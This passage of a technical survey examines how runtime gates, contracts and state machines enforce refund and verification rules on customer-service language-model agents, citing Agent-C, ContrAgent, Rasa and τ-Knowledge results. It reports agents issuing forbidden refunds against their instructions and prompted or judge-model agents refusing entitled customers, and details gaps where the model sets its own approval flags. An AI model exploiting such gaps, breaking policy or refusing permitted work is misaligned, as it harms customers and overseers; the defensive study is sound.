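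Schneider calls such machines security automata in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). One of the paper's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. That automaton also has two states, but reading the file removes a permission, whereas authentication grants one.

### What a gate cannot guarantee

Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce at all. The monitor watches a program one step at a time and can stop it before a step that would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later. Any rule it enforces must then meet three requirements:

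1. The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. The program might end at that point, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. The refund rule is one because the bad event, a refund without valid authentication, happens at a definite step and no later step undoes it. Basin et al. (2012) classify history-dependent access rules in general as safety properties. Current agent monitors still check rules of this kind. *VIGIL* (2026) cites Schneider's limit and checks, for example, that an action runs only after a specific guard.

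Safety properties are convenient because separate gates can enforce them together. If the shop has one gate each for authentication, ownership and delivery date, a refund goes through only if it meets all three conditions, so different people can write and test the gates. But making a gate stricter never breaks a safety property, and a gate that blocks every refund satisfies all of the shop's refund rules. A test of whether a gate prevents violations therefore also has to count the legitimate refunds that still go through.

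"Tell the customer the outcome" is a different kind of rule. Suppose the agent has just refunded the 80 euros and hasn't yet written to the customer. The monitor can't treat this as a violation, because the next step may be the message. This remains true as long as the conversation is open, so the monitor never reaches a step where it should stop the agent. Stopping the agent would also prevent it from sending the message. Rules that require something good to happen eventually are called liveness properties, and a monitor that can only stop a run cannot guarantee them.

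Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. After a customer pays for a service, an automaton can block everything the seller does except providing it, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. The shop could likewise block every other tool call after a refund until the agent has written to the customer. This would stop the agent from moving on to another order too soon, but not from crashing or ending the conversation first.

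A deadline only partly helps. "Within five minutes" is a safety property, since the agent violates it at a definite moment, but the monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. The monitor can enforce "within three steps" by stopping the agent before it takes a fourth, but the customer still wouldn't have heard anything, even though the rule would hold.

The simplest solution is to have ordinary code in the runtime, rather than the model, e-mail the customer when `issue_refund` returns a confirmation. Schneider's limit doesn't apply, because the runtime adds its own action instead of only stopping the agent's. The e-mail can still fail for the usual reasons, but it no longer depends on what the model does next.

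Another way around the limit is to check the agent's plan before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind in which a model first writes its whole plan as a short program. CaMeLoT converts that program into a state machine and runs a model checker, which examines every possible path through it. The checker can test, for example, whether an agent that opens a ticket eventually closes it on every path. If a plan fails, the model receives the failing path and tries to repair the plan. This suits a refund conversation less well, because the agent often can't plan the later steps until the customer has answered. Even if the plan includes sending a message, the message may fail to send.

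### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues tested temporal rules on the shop and the airline of the original tau-bench. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for writing rules, with operators such as "before" and "after". The "before" rule for looking up an order requires the agent to have found the customer by e-mail address earlier, and adds three conditions:

- The search found a customer.
- That customer owns the order.
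- The order exists.

The rule therefore combines an order condition with a binding condition. The customer number comes from the result of the earlier call, and the owner from the shop's database, through a read-only function that the developers must supply.

When the model wants to make a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It collects the tool name and the arguments from the model's output.
2. It runs the read-only functions that the rules for this tool need.
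3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, which is the list of earlier calls and their results.
4. It passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.
5. If the trace can still satisfy the rules, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

With open models, Agent-C can do this while the model is generating, by going back to the start of the tool name and continuing from there. Providers of closed models don't reveal the word-by-word probabilities this requires, so for Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C waits for the complete call and prompts the model again if the solver rejects it. After too many failed attempts, the model receives an error message with the possible reasons.

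Kamath and colleagues measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the specified rules, and utility, the share in which it broke none and also completed the task. These are the results on the 165 ordinary tasks:

| Model and domain | Conformance without | Conformance with | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
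| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The evaluation also included 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order charged to a credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund even though its instructions prohibited it. On the retail half of these tasks, it conformed in 23.5 percent of cases without Agent-C and carried out the harmful request in 29.4 percent. With Agent-C, neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 carried out any harmful requests. Across all tasks, including the adversarial ones, conformance rose with Agent-C from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent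 for GPT-5.

The 100 percent conformance follows from the design, as it would with any correct gate, and doesn't depend on intervening during generation. When Kamath and colleagues switched off that intervention for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, conformance stayed at 100 percent, while utility in retail fell from 42.1 to 36.5 percent. The gain in utility is more informative, though part of it may come from how utility is defined. An agent that completes a task but breaks a rule on the way scores zero, so preventing the violation can raise the score even if the agent completes no more tasks than before.

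The figure also depends on the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them for the solver, which differ slightly from the shop's policy. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their example of the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", whether or not the card exists. Unless the tool itself rejects it, a refund to an invented gift card would count as conforming.

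The policy also requires the customer to confirm every change. Agent-C adds a tool for this, `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer said yes. If the agent calls it without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule. Other parts of the policy, such as not making up information, concern what the agent writes, and a list of tool calls doesn't show whether the agent followed them. So "100% conformance" means that no tool call broke the encoded rules, assuming the database functions are accurate and the agent records only real confirmations.

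Schneider's limit also applies to Agent-C's "after" rules. A rule that the agent must close every file it opens doesn't stop the agent from opening a file, since the agent may still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in an error, and its guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that uses automata instead of a solver. It stores each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption is what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid information about refund limits, and the guarantee is what the agent must do in return, such as keep refunds within those limits. If something goes wrong, the operator can see whether the assumption or the guarantee failed.

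ContrAgent compiles both parts into automata like the one for logout and advances them by one event for each call. If approval has come through but the agent proposes a $50 refund when the limit is $42, the guarantee fails and the call doesn't run. The agent receives a short explanation and, where possible, the step it should take first. The time per check doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. On SOPBench, the benchmark of written procedures, the median check took about a tenth of a millisecond.

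For liveness rules, ContrAgent keeps a list of actions the agent must still take. If a rule requires a confirmation after each refund, that action stays on the list until the agent sends the confirmation. At the end of the session, the agent receives a reminder of anything still open, and if it doesn't act, ContrAgent marks the contract as failed. The shop would then at least know which customers hadn't received a confirmation.

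Xiao and colleagues compared four conditions on SOPBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The agent had no procedure at all, had the procedure in its prompt, worked under a second model that judged each call, or worked under ContrAgent. The first table gives success, the percentage of permitted tasks that the agent completed:

| Success in | No procedure | Procedure in prompt | Second model as judge | ContrAgent |
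|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70 | 58 | 42 | 70 |
| Driving licences | 100 | 72 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthcare | 90 | 52 | 20 | 83 |
| Hotel | 100 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| Library | 80 | 48 | 22 | 80 |
| University | 100 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Online market | 100 | 92 | 15 | 100 |
| Mean | 91 | 64 | 24 | 90 |

The second gives safety, the percentage of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action didn't happen:

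| Safety in | No procedure | Procedure in prompt | Second model as judge | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Driving licences | 60 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Healthcare | 48 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Hotel | 0 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Library | 25 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| University | 8 | 82 | 88 | 83 |
| Online market | 20 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Mean | 32 | 94 | 98 | 98 |

The prompted agent was nearly as safe as the agent with ContrAgent, but it refused many customers who were entitled to what they asked for. The second model wrongly refused customers much more often, and only about a quarter of the permitted tasks succeeded.

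The length of the procedure made a large difference. On tasks with one or two conditions, both agents had perfect safety, but the prompted agent completed 87 percent of the permitted tasks and the agent with ContrAgent only 78 percent. With ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed 18 percent of the permitted tasks and the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. A shop with two simple rules might therefore lose little by relying on the prompt, at least with this model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's mean safety fell from 94 to 45 percent. ContrAgent's stayed at 98 percent, though its success rate fell from 90 to 68 percent.

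Xiao and colleagues attribute ContrAgent's two visible shortfalls to the agent and the scoring. In healthcare, the agent was told that a call was blocked and could have tried again, but didn't. In the university domain, the agent made a permitted change that the benchmark couldn't distinguish from the forbidden one.

The comparison is somewhat favourable to ContrAgent. Its contracts come from the benchmark's own structured rules, which a shop with a prose policy doesn't have. The experiment also didn't test an agent that both sees the procedure and works behind a gate, though most companies would probably want both. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, and nobody else has yet repeated the test.

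In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which various models had broken a rule. The contracts caught 75.1 percent of them. Correcting the most important input to the checks raised this only to 75.4 percent, so the contracts missed the rest mainly because they didn't cover the rules that were broken, not because events were misread. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught only 54.7 percent of 95 unsafe runs. The agents in those recordings had the procedures in their prompts, so perhaps the remaining violations were unusually difficult. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1 percent of the safe runs.

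Rules that depend on the company's records are the most likely to be missing. For τ²-Bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that ContrAgent could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that needed facts from the database. For order 4417, ContrAgent could check that authentication came first, but it would need the shop's records to check the owner and delivery date.

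## Workflow state: the facts a gate is allowed to trust

A correctly written precondition can still allow a wrong refund if it relies on incorrect facts. The refund precondition checks whether the customer has authenticated, whether the agent has retrieved the policy and, for larger amounts, whether a person has approved the refund. The order database contains none of these facts, so the runtime has to record them during the conversation. The gate's protection therefore depends on what the runtime records and where that information comes from.

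### What a usable fact contains

The simplest record of a successful login is a field named `authenticated` with the value "true". It doesn't show which customer authenticated, what checked the customer's identity or how long ago this happened. A refund gate needs a fuller record, which holds the fact itself and four further details:

- the writer, meaning the person or software that established the fact
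- the subject, meaning the customer and, where it matters, the order, amount and payment method
- the time of writing and the time of expiry
- the number of calls the fact can justify

Suppose customer 208 also wants to return order 4530, which cost 250 euros. This is above the shop's limit of 200 euros, so an employee looks at the case and approves it. The runtime might then hold these records:

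| | Authentication | Approval | Policy retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | identity confirmed | refund approved | policy text returned |
| Writer | identity service | employee 17, on the staff screen | runtime, from the result of `search_policy` |
| Subject | customer 208, in this chat | customer 208, order 4530, 250 euros, original card | refund policy, version 7 |
| Written | 14:02 | 14:10 | 14:03 |
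| Expires | 14:32 | 18:00 the next day | when version 8 takes effect |
| Uses | any number | one | any number |

The table leaves out the delivery date and the price because the company's database already has them, and the gate should look them up at the moment of the call. A copy the runtime saved from `get_order` ten minutes earlier could miss a refund an employee has issued since.

A fact *f* counts towards a call at time *t* if

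writer(*f*) ∈ *W* ∧ subject(*f*) matches the call ∧ *t* < expiry(*f*) ∧ uses(*f*) ≥ 1,

where *W* is the set of writers that the shop accepts for this kind of fact. Each part of the test settles a case that a true-or-false field gets wrong.

**The customer changes during the chat.** Customer 208 finishes on a shared computer, and customer 311 logs in to the same chat. A field that contains only "authenticated" has the same value for both. If the record also identifies the customer, the runtime replaces 208 with 311, and the approval for order 4530 no longer matches. But if customer 208 hands the keyboard to someone else, no record shows the change. The shop can only limit the damage, by letting the authentication expire quickly or by asking for a new code just before the refund. τ-Knowledge (Shi et al.) accepts this risk for its bank by instructing the agent that it needn't verify a customer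 more than once per conversation.

**The agent tries to use one approval for two refunds.** The 250 euros go out, the customer complains that nothing has arrived, and the agent calls `issue_refund` again with the same arguments. The approval's writer, subject and time still match, and the amount is still no more than the price. Only the use count, now zero, blocks the call. A model can request both refunds in a single reply, so the runtime has to check and reduce the count in one indivisible step. Otherwise both calls could pass the check before either reduces the count. If the payment system then times out, the runtime can't tell whether the money moved, so it should leave the count at zero until someone has checked.

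**The customer comes back the next day.** At 10:00 the authentication has expired, so the customer has to enter a new code, but the employee's approval is valid until 18:00 and doesn't have to be renewed. If yesterday was the last day of the 30-day refund period, a gate that uses today's date will block a refund that the customer requested in time. The policy therefore has to specify which day counts. If it is the day of the request, the runtime also needs to know when the customer first asked, which it can take from the message's timestamp.

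### Who can write a fact

A good test of any fact in the workflow state is whether the model could produce it on its own. By this test, facts written by an identity service are the most trustworthy. The agent can't log anyone in by itself, because `authenticate_customer` needs a one-time code that the agent doesn't have until the customer types it.

Results from tools that read the company's records come next. The model chooses which order to look up but doesn't control the delivery date the tool returns. But some records contain text that began as someone's claim. One of the bank's documents in τ-Knowledge instructs the agent to recalculate the amount in a dispute record rather than rely on the `expected_rewards` field, presumably because the field contains what the customer hoped for.

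A customer's messages are the best evidence of what the customer wants, but they don't reliably show whether the customer is entitled to it. In one task that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent files a dispute and learns from the system that it is still under review. The customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents credited the money without checking the dispute's status. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4 percent of failures to this kind of misplaced trust. A gate that reads the status from the database would have blocked the credit.

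The model is the least trustworthy source of workflow state, because its account of what happened is only its interpretation of text that other people partly wrote. NOMOS, a system that turns written policies into gates, accepts facts only from tool results and user turns. A model can still safely record things that don't unlock anything, such as a customer's reason for returning a jacket.

It is easy to lose track of who supplied a value once it passes through the model. In *Replacement-card assistant with Rasa address checks*, Rivera builds an assistant for an invented bank whose callers can have a new card sent to an address they give during the call. The function that orders the card has to know whether the address was on file or came up in the conversation, but it receives only the text of the address, which doesn't show its source. Stricter identity checks aren't enough, because the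 attacker in this example already has credentials that pass.

Rivera's function works out where the address came from by comparing it with the ones on file. It requires a medium level of verification for an address on file, plus a seven-day wait after the address was added, and a high level for any other address. The function reads the verification level from a part of memory that the model can't write to, and refuses the order if it can't read the level. The shop's gate can check the payment method in the same way. The argument looks identical whether the model copied the card number from `get_order` or from the customer's last message, so the gate compares it with the card on the order.

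It also helps if only one piece of code writes each important fact. In a second tutorial, Rivera's *Bank assistant with shared sign-in using Rasa*, only `verify_passphrase` writes the customer number that the balance and transfer functions read. A developer checking how the number could be wrong then has only one function to inspect.

### A field that the model can set

Rasa, which makes software for building customer-service assistants, has a framework, Maestro, that lets developers put conditions on tools. Its documentation shows how easily a gate can end up relying on the model. The running example in Rasa's *Tool Constraints* is a bank assistant that replaces credit cards. The tool `process_card_replacement` stays out of the model's list of tools until the field `order_confirmed` is true. The field's description is "The customer explicitly approved placing the order", but its definition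 includes `llm_settable: true`, which lets the model set the field itself.

According to Rasa's *memory.yml* reference page, this line lets the model write the field itself, using a built-in tool named `set_fields`. The default is false. Rasa recommends keeping it false for anything a tool works out, such as whether an account is eligible for a replacement, and setting it to true for decisions that the customer states and the model records. Rasa evidently counts the approval as one of these decisions.

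The sample gate therefore enforces the sequence "the model sets `order_confirmed`, then the model can order the card". If the model misreads "I suppose I'll need a new one" as approval, or sets the field without asking, the condition holds and the tool appears. Rasa's *Guarantees & Guardrails* promises that "the guarantee doesn't depend on the model choosing to follow it". This is true of the hiding, since the model can't see the tool while the field is false. But the model decides when the field becomes true, so whether the customer has really approved still depends on the model. (The tool `action_confirmed` in Agent-C has the same weakness.)

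The same documentation page describes a stronger option, `requires_confirmation`. When the model calls the tool, the runtime prompts the customer to confirm and runs the call only if they say yes.

| | `order_confirmed`, set by the model | `requires_confirmation` |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes sure the customer is asked | the model | the runtime |
| What the approval covers | whatever the model had in mind | one pending call with its arguments |
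| If nobody asks the customer | the field can still become true | the call doesn't run |

The option is off by default. If the developer supplies a fixed question, the model doesn't write the question either, but something still has to interpret a reply such as "go on then". Rasa's fuller sample uses both the field and the confirmation, so a wrong value in the field does little harm. It only makes the runtime ask the customer too early.

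A customer's confirmation should also come after the request for it. Rasa skips questions the customer has already answered, unless the developer sets `ask_before_filling`. This is convenient for a delivery address, but a customer who opens with "replace my card, and yes, I confirm" hasn't yet seen what they are confirming. Rivera notes in *Card-order confirmation and delivery checks in Rasa* that the tests for `requires_confirmation` distinguish a later confirmation from an answer in the original request. Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar pause in which a user or another system approves or denies each waiting call by its identifier. A second refund would be a new call with a new identifier, so it would need its own approval.

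Even a perfect confirmation shows only that the customer wants the action, which is why Rivera keeps the address check separate. In a refund chat, nearly every customer will say yes to receiving money. Asking is still useful if the question includes the order number and amount, because customer 208 might notice that the agent is about to refund order 4471. But the customer's answer can't replace the employee's decision on 250 euros.

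Rasa has since tightened its rules. In the Maestro documentation, a developer could let the model set even a shared field such as `authenticated`. The later version of Rasa's *memory.yml*, for a product now named Mantle, rejects this when the developer builds the assistant. Only a tool, a button or data from the start of the session can write a shared field. Session data can write only the fields that the developer has marked for it, so a customer's app can't log someone in by sending a value named `authenticated`. A button is a good compromise when the customer has to decide something because, as Rasa explains, the tap writes the value without going through the model. The card-replacement sample, however, still lets the model set the approval.

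Mantle also locks every shared field from its first write until the session ends. This stops customer 311 from taking over customer 208's chat, but it also stops a logout from clearing the field, so the shop would have to end the session. Fields that belong to one task, such as `order_confirmed`, return to their initial value when the customer starts that task again. An old approval therefore doesn't carry over to a new card order, though nothing in the sample clears it after the tool has run once. Developers can't give a field an expiry time, subject or use count as an attribute, so a shop that wants these has to store them as additional fields and write the code that checks them.

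### What `log_verification` establishes

The bank in τ-Knowledge has a tool whose name suggests an identity check. Shi and colleagues print the agent's instructions, which divide the work as follows:

1. The agent looks up the customer's record with a read tool.
2. It compares the record with what the customer has said. At least two of four details have to match (date of birth, e-mail address, phone number and postal address), and a name or user number isn't enough.
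3. It calls `log_verification` to enter the result in the bank's verification records.

The model makes the comparison in the second step, and `log_verification` records the model's conclusion. A successful call shows only that the agent reported a match, which may be wrong.

Having the tool compare its arguments with the database wouldn't help much. The agent has already read the customer's record by the time it calls the tool, so all four correct values are in the conversation. The model could copy the date of birth from the record instead of from the customer's message, and the tool would find a match. The one-time code in `authenticate_customer` avoids this problem because no read tool returns it. A bank that prefers to ask for personal details could send the customer's answers straight to a checking service and let the agent read the record only after the service confirms a match.

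This affects how to read the results of Lim and colleagues, who required a successful `log_verification` call before any of the bank's state-changing tools could run. None of 467 state-changing calls ran before that check was logged. The gate prevents the common mistake of forgetting the identity check altogether. But the experiment measured whether a log entry came first, so it doesn't show how many of those entries were correct. The unauthorized-write rate, which they use to compare agents, doesn't show this either.

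### Retrieving the policy

The shop also wants the agent to read the refund policy before it pays, so that the refund follows the policy. A gate can't check compliance directly from a record of the search. Whether the agent fetched a document, whether that document was the right and current one, and whether the agent applied it correctly are separate questions.

A gate can easily check that a search has succeeded, but that fact establishes little. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that offers a model only the tools it needs at the moment. One of its example conditions is `only_after_search`. If the shop's gate required only that some search had succeeded, a search for "gift wrapping" would satisfy it. In τ-Knowledge, agents often searched without finding what they needed. With the same search method, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved an average of 57 percent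 of the necessary documents, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off retrieved only 28 percent.

A gate can check the second claim if the documents have identifiers, version numbers and dates. One task in τ-Knowledge shows why the dates matter. A business owner wants the bank to recommend one checking account and one savings account, and three accounts of each type meet her requirements. Promotion notices break the tie, and the bank has an October and a November notice for each type, which favour different accounts. The October notices expired on 12 November, and the simulated date is 14 November. An agent that relies on an October notice will recommend the wrong account, even though the notice is genuine and on the right subject. A runtime with access to the dates can remove expired notices from the search results or reject them as evidence.

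A gate cannot verify the third claim, that the model applied the policy, because that happens inside the model. When Shi and colleagues put exactly the necessary documents into the prompt, the best model completed 39.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 25.5 percent for the best agent that had to search. When they put in the entire collection, success peaked at about 12 percent. Lim and colleagues later reached 52.7 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the necessary documents. Some failures have causes other than a misapplied policy, since one wrong argument is enough to fail a long task. Even so, a gate that treats "policy retrieved" as "policy followed" would be wrong much of the time.

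The shop has two better options. The first is to require the model to name the clause it relies on, so that a refund call includes a reference such as "clause R-3, version 7". The gate can then check that the clause exists, is in force, covers refunds and was among the search results in this chat. This catches an outdated policy, and an employee who reviews the refund can see which rule the agent cited. But a model can cite the 30-day clause correctly and still refund an order that arrived 34 days ago.

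The gate can instead compute eligibility from the order's delivery date, so that the refund on day 34 fails whatever the model has read or cited. For rules like this one, also requiring the agent to have retrieved the policy adds no protection and can block a refund that every other check would allow. The agent should still retrieve the policy so that it can explain a refusal correctly.

Computing eligibility has a drawback, because the rule now exists in both the policy text and the code. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days in the text and nobody changes the code, the agent will refuse customers whom the gate would pay, or promise one thing and do another. Shi and colleagues used a method that could prevent this, although they used it only to build a benchmark. They first stored their bank's fees, limits and waiting periods in a structured database, then generated the bank's documents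 from it. A shop could keep the number of days in one table and use that value in both the policy text and the gate.

Some rules can't be reduced to a number. If the policy allows a late refund for goods that were "faulty on arrival", code can't judge the customer's photograph. The gate can instead check for the clause identifier and an approval from an employee who has seen both the clause and the photograph.

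### Tools with unguessable names

An agent has to retrieve a document before a call if the call needs something that only the document contains. The hidden tools in τ-Knowledge work this way. The agent has to find a tool's name, such as `close_bank_account_7392`, in a document, unlock the tool by that exact name, and read which arguments it takes before calling it. Without access to the documents, agents completed about 2 percent of the tasks on average, and those successes came from two tasks that test whether the agent admits it has no information.

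Models make up plausible tool names. Lim and colleagues found that a small model, LFM-2.5, made 20 calls to tools that didn't exist, such as `get_user_information_by_phone_number`. If the bank had used names without random digits, some guesses like these would have worked.

A secret name is weak protection for money, however. A call that uses the name shows that the model has it, but not how the model got it. The model could have learned it from a customer who saw it in an old chat, or from its training data, since Shi and colleagues' paper prints many of the names. Four digits also allow only 10,000 combinations, and the printed examples are less random than they look. Three tools share the suffix 7291, and the tools for freezing and unfreezing a debit card end in 3892 and 3893.

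Even if the agent found a tool's name in the right document, the name isn't tied to a customer, an account or a date, and the same name works for closing any account at the bank. The document may also lack a rule the agent needs. In one task, a customer asks the agent to close two accounts and open two others, but closing either account first makes the customer ineligible for a new business account. The agent has to combine rules from separate documents to find the right order.

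A shop can get proof of retrieval from the runtime, without using a secret. The runtime delivers the search results to the model, so it can record which document and version it delivered, in which chat and when. The gate can then read that record.

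## State machines: tying tools to the phase of a conversation

Many developers divide the conversation into phases, such as identifying the customer, reviewing the order and paying, and give the agent different tools in each phase. This works well for long procedures with a fixed order. It is a weaker way to prevent unauthorized refunds than a gate that checks each fact in the workflow state separately, because the software can be wrong about which phase the conversation is in.

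### The refund as a state machine

A state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state whenever something happens. If it controls tools, it also has a permitted set of tools for each state. Two functions describe it:

δ: *S* × *E* → *S* and *T*: *S* → sets of tools,

where *S* is the set of states and *E* is the set of events, such as tool results and employees' decisions. δ(*s*, *e*) is the state that follows *s* after the event *e*, and *T*(*s*) is the set of tools the agent can call in *s*. *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating example conversations, also gives each tool a guard, which is a condition on the current state. In its car example, the agent can start the engine only when the doors are locked and the driver is pressing the brake.

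For refunds, each state is a phase of the conversation. The shop could use this machine:

| Phase | Permitted tools | Event | Next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | `authenticate_customer`, `search_policy` | authentication succeeds | Review |
| Identify | | a third code fails | Person |
| Review | `search_policy`, `get_order` | policy retrieved; order eligible; at most 200 euros | Pay |
| Review | | policy retrieved; order eligible; above 200 euros | Person |
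| Review | | order too old or not this customer's | Close |
| Pay | `issue_refund` | refund confirmed | Close |
| Pay | | payment system returns an error | Person |
| Person | none | employee has identified the customer and approves | Pay |
| Person | | employee settles the case another way | Close |
| Close | `search_policy` | customer asks about another order | Review |

A logout in any phase returns the conversation to Identify. For order 4417, the conversation starts in Identify, moves to Review when the one-time code is correct, and moves to Pay once the agent has both the policy and the order. Confirmation of the 80 euros then moves it to Close.

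The phase limits which tools the agent can call, but not the arguments it passes. In Pay, the model could still request a refund on order 4471, so the shop also needs the binding condition on the call, or code that fills in the order number from the Review phase.

### Steering the agent and watching its calls

The two-state automaton for the logout rule is also a state machine, but it only monitors calls and doesn't affect the agent until one breaks the rule. A phase machine changes the agent's instructions and tools for the next step.

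*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates both in one system, which responds to computer incidents. Its workflow uses LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain for building agents as graphs of steps. The workflow leaves out moves that make no sense in the current state, and a separate monitor then decides whether a remaining action, such as a destructive repair, may run. The monitor doesn't receive the model's notes, so the model can't talk its way past it. (The demonstration consists of four runs, which is enough to show how the parts fit together but not how well they work.)

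The reliability of either kind of machine depends on what sets the current state. In the logout automaton, the runtime sets it from the results of authentication and logout, while in phase machines the model often does. LangChain's *Build customer support with handoffs* builds an assistant for broken devices with three steps: checking the warranty, classifying the problem and resolving it. A field named `current_step` determines the instructions and tools. When a customer says that a phone is under warranty, the model calls `record_warranty_status`, which stores the answer and moves the conversation to the next step. Nothing in the sample looks up the warranty, so the move depends on what the customer says and how the model interprets it. That is acceptable for repair advice, but for a refund, the tool that changes the phase should also perform the check, such as `authenticate_customer`.

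Salesforce's Agent Script, a language for building customer-service agents, supports both approaches. Its phases are "subagents", each with its own instructions and tools. In one sample, a job interview, the model judges each answer and sets the variable that selects the next subagent. For identity checks, Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* recommends putting a conditional transition at the top of the instructions. This line of code sends the conversation to the Identity subagent before the model receives a prompt if `verified` is false. In Salesforce's *Agentforce Example*, a scripted process compares the customer's verification code with the one it e-mailed and returns true or false, so the model doesn't decide whether the code is correct.

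*SHERPA* (2025), another framework for controlling language models with state machines, lets a developer choose for each machine whether rules or a language model selects the next transition. A model is more flexible when it's unclear what the customer wants. But if its choice of phase also unlocks payments, the shop is again relying on the model's judgment.

### A seven-phase machine in a bank

Lim and colleagues tested whether a phase machine makes an agent more successful or more compliant. They used the 97 tasks of τ-Knowledge's simulated bank and compared three agents:

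- The unaided agent had the benchmark's ordinary instructions and could call any tool at any time.
- The second agent also had three skill files, which are written guides to the bank's procedures, the structure of a conversation and how to search the documents. They added about 4,600 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt.
- The third agent went through seven phases: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution, confirmation and complete.

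In the phase machine, code chose the phase before each reply, using stored flags, a task list and counts of failed calls. The model then received a short instruction and the tools for that phase. Customers who only wanted information went to an advisory phase, and conversations where a tool kept failing went to an escalation phase. The code also put the customer's requests in order using five keyword rules, such as opening an account before closing one.

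Each agent attempted every task once with each of five models, under two retrieval conditions. In one, the necessary documents were already in the prompt ("given"). In the other, the agent had to find them with a search engine that matches text by meaning ("searched"). DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customer throughout. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Given: unaided | Given: skill files | Given: machine | Searched: unaided | Searched: skill files | Searched: machine |
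|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.2 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

Agents completed fewer tasks with the state machine than without it. In 178 cases, the agent succeeded either only with the machine or only without it, and in 132 of those it succeeded without it. When the agents were given the documents, the drop was statistically significant for every model except Qwen3.5-Flash. One direct cause was wrong arguments. With the machine, the share of state-changing calls with correct arguments fell in nine of the ten combinations of model and retrieval setting. For Haiku with the documents given, it fell from 51.5 to 16.7 percent.

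Limiting which tools an agent can use at each step also cannot improve on the best performance the same model could achieve with all of them. A phase machine can therefore raise success only by preventing mistakes the model would otherwise have made, and this one seems to have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

Skill files had almost no overall effect on success. The agent succeeded only with them on 73 tasks and only without them on 71. But skill files trailed 36 to 49 when the agent was given the documents and led 37 to 22 when it had to search, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Lim and colleagues conclude that written guidance mainly makes up for information the agent lacks, which would explain why it is less useful when the right documents are already in the prompt.

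Success was only half of the question, since the main purpose of the machine's verification phase was compliance. The next table gives the unauthorized-write rate, the percentage of tasks with a state-changing call before verification:

| Model | Given: unaided | Given: skill files | Given: machine | Searched: unaided | Searched: skill files | Searched: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
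| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 10.4 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 14.6 | 3.1 | 13.5 |

The largest improvement was for Haiku with the documents given. Skill files reduced its rate from 41.7 to 15.6 percent and the state machine reduced it to 11.7 percent, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically reliable. Both also lowered success, from 25.0 percent to 15.6 percent with skill files and 5.3 percent with the machine. Neither method helped where the unaided agent already verified customers reliably, and the machine made DeepSeek-V4-Flash significantly worse when it had to search.

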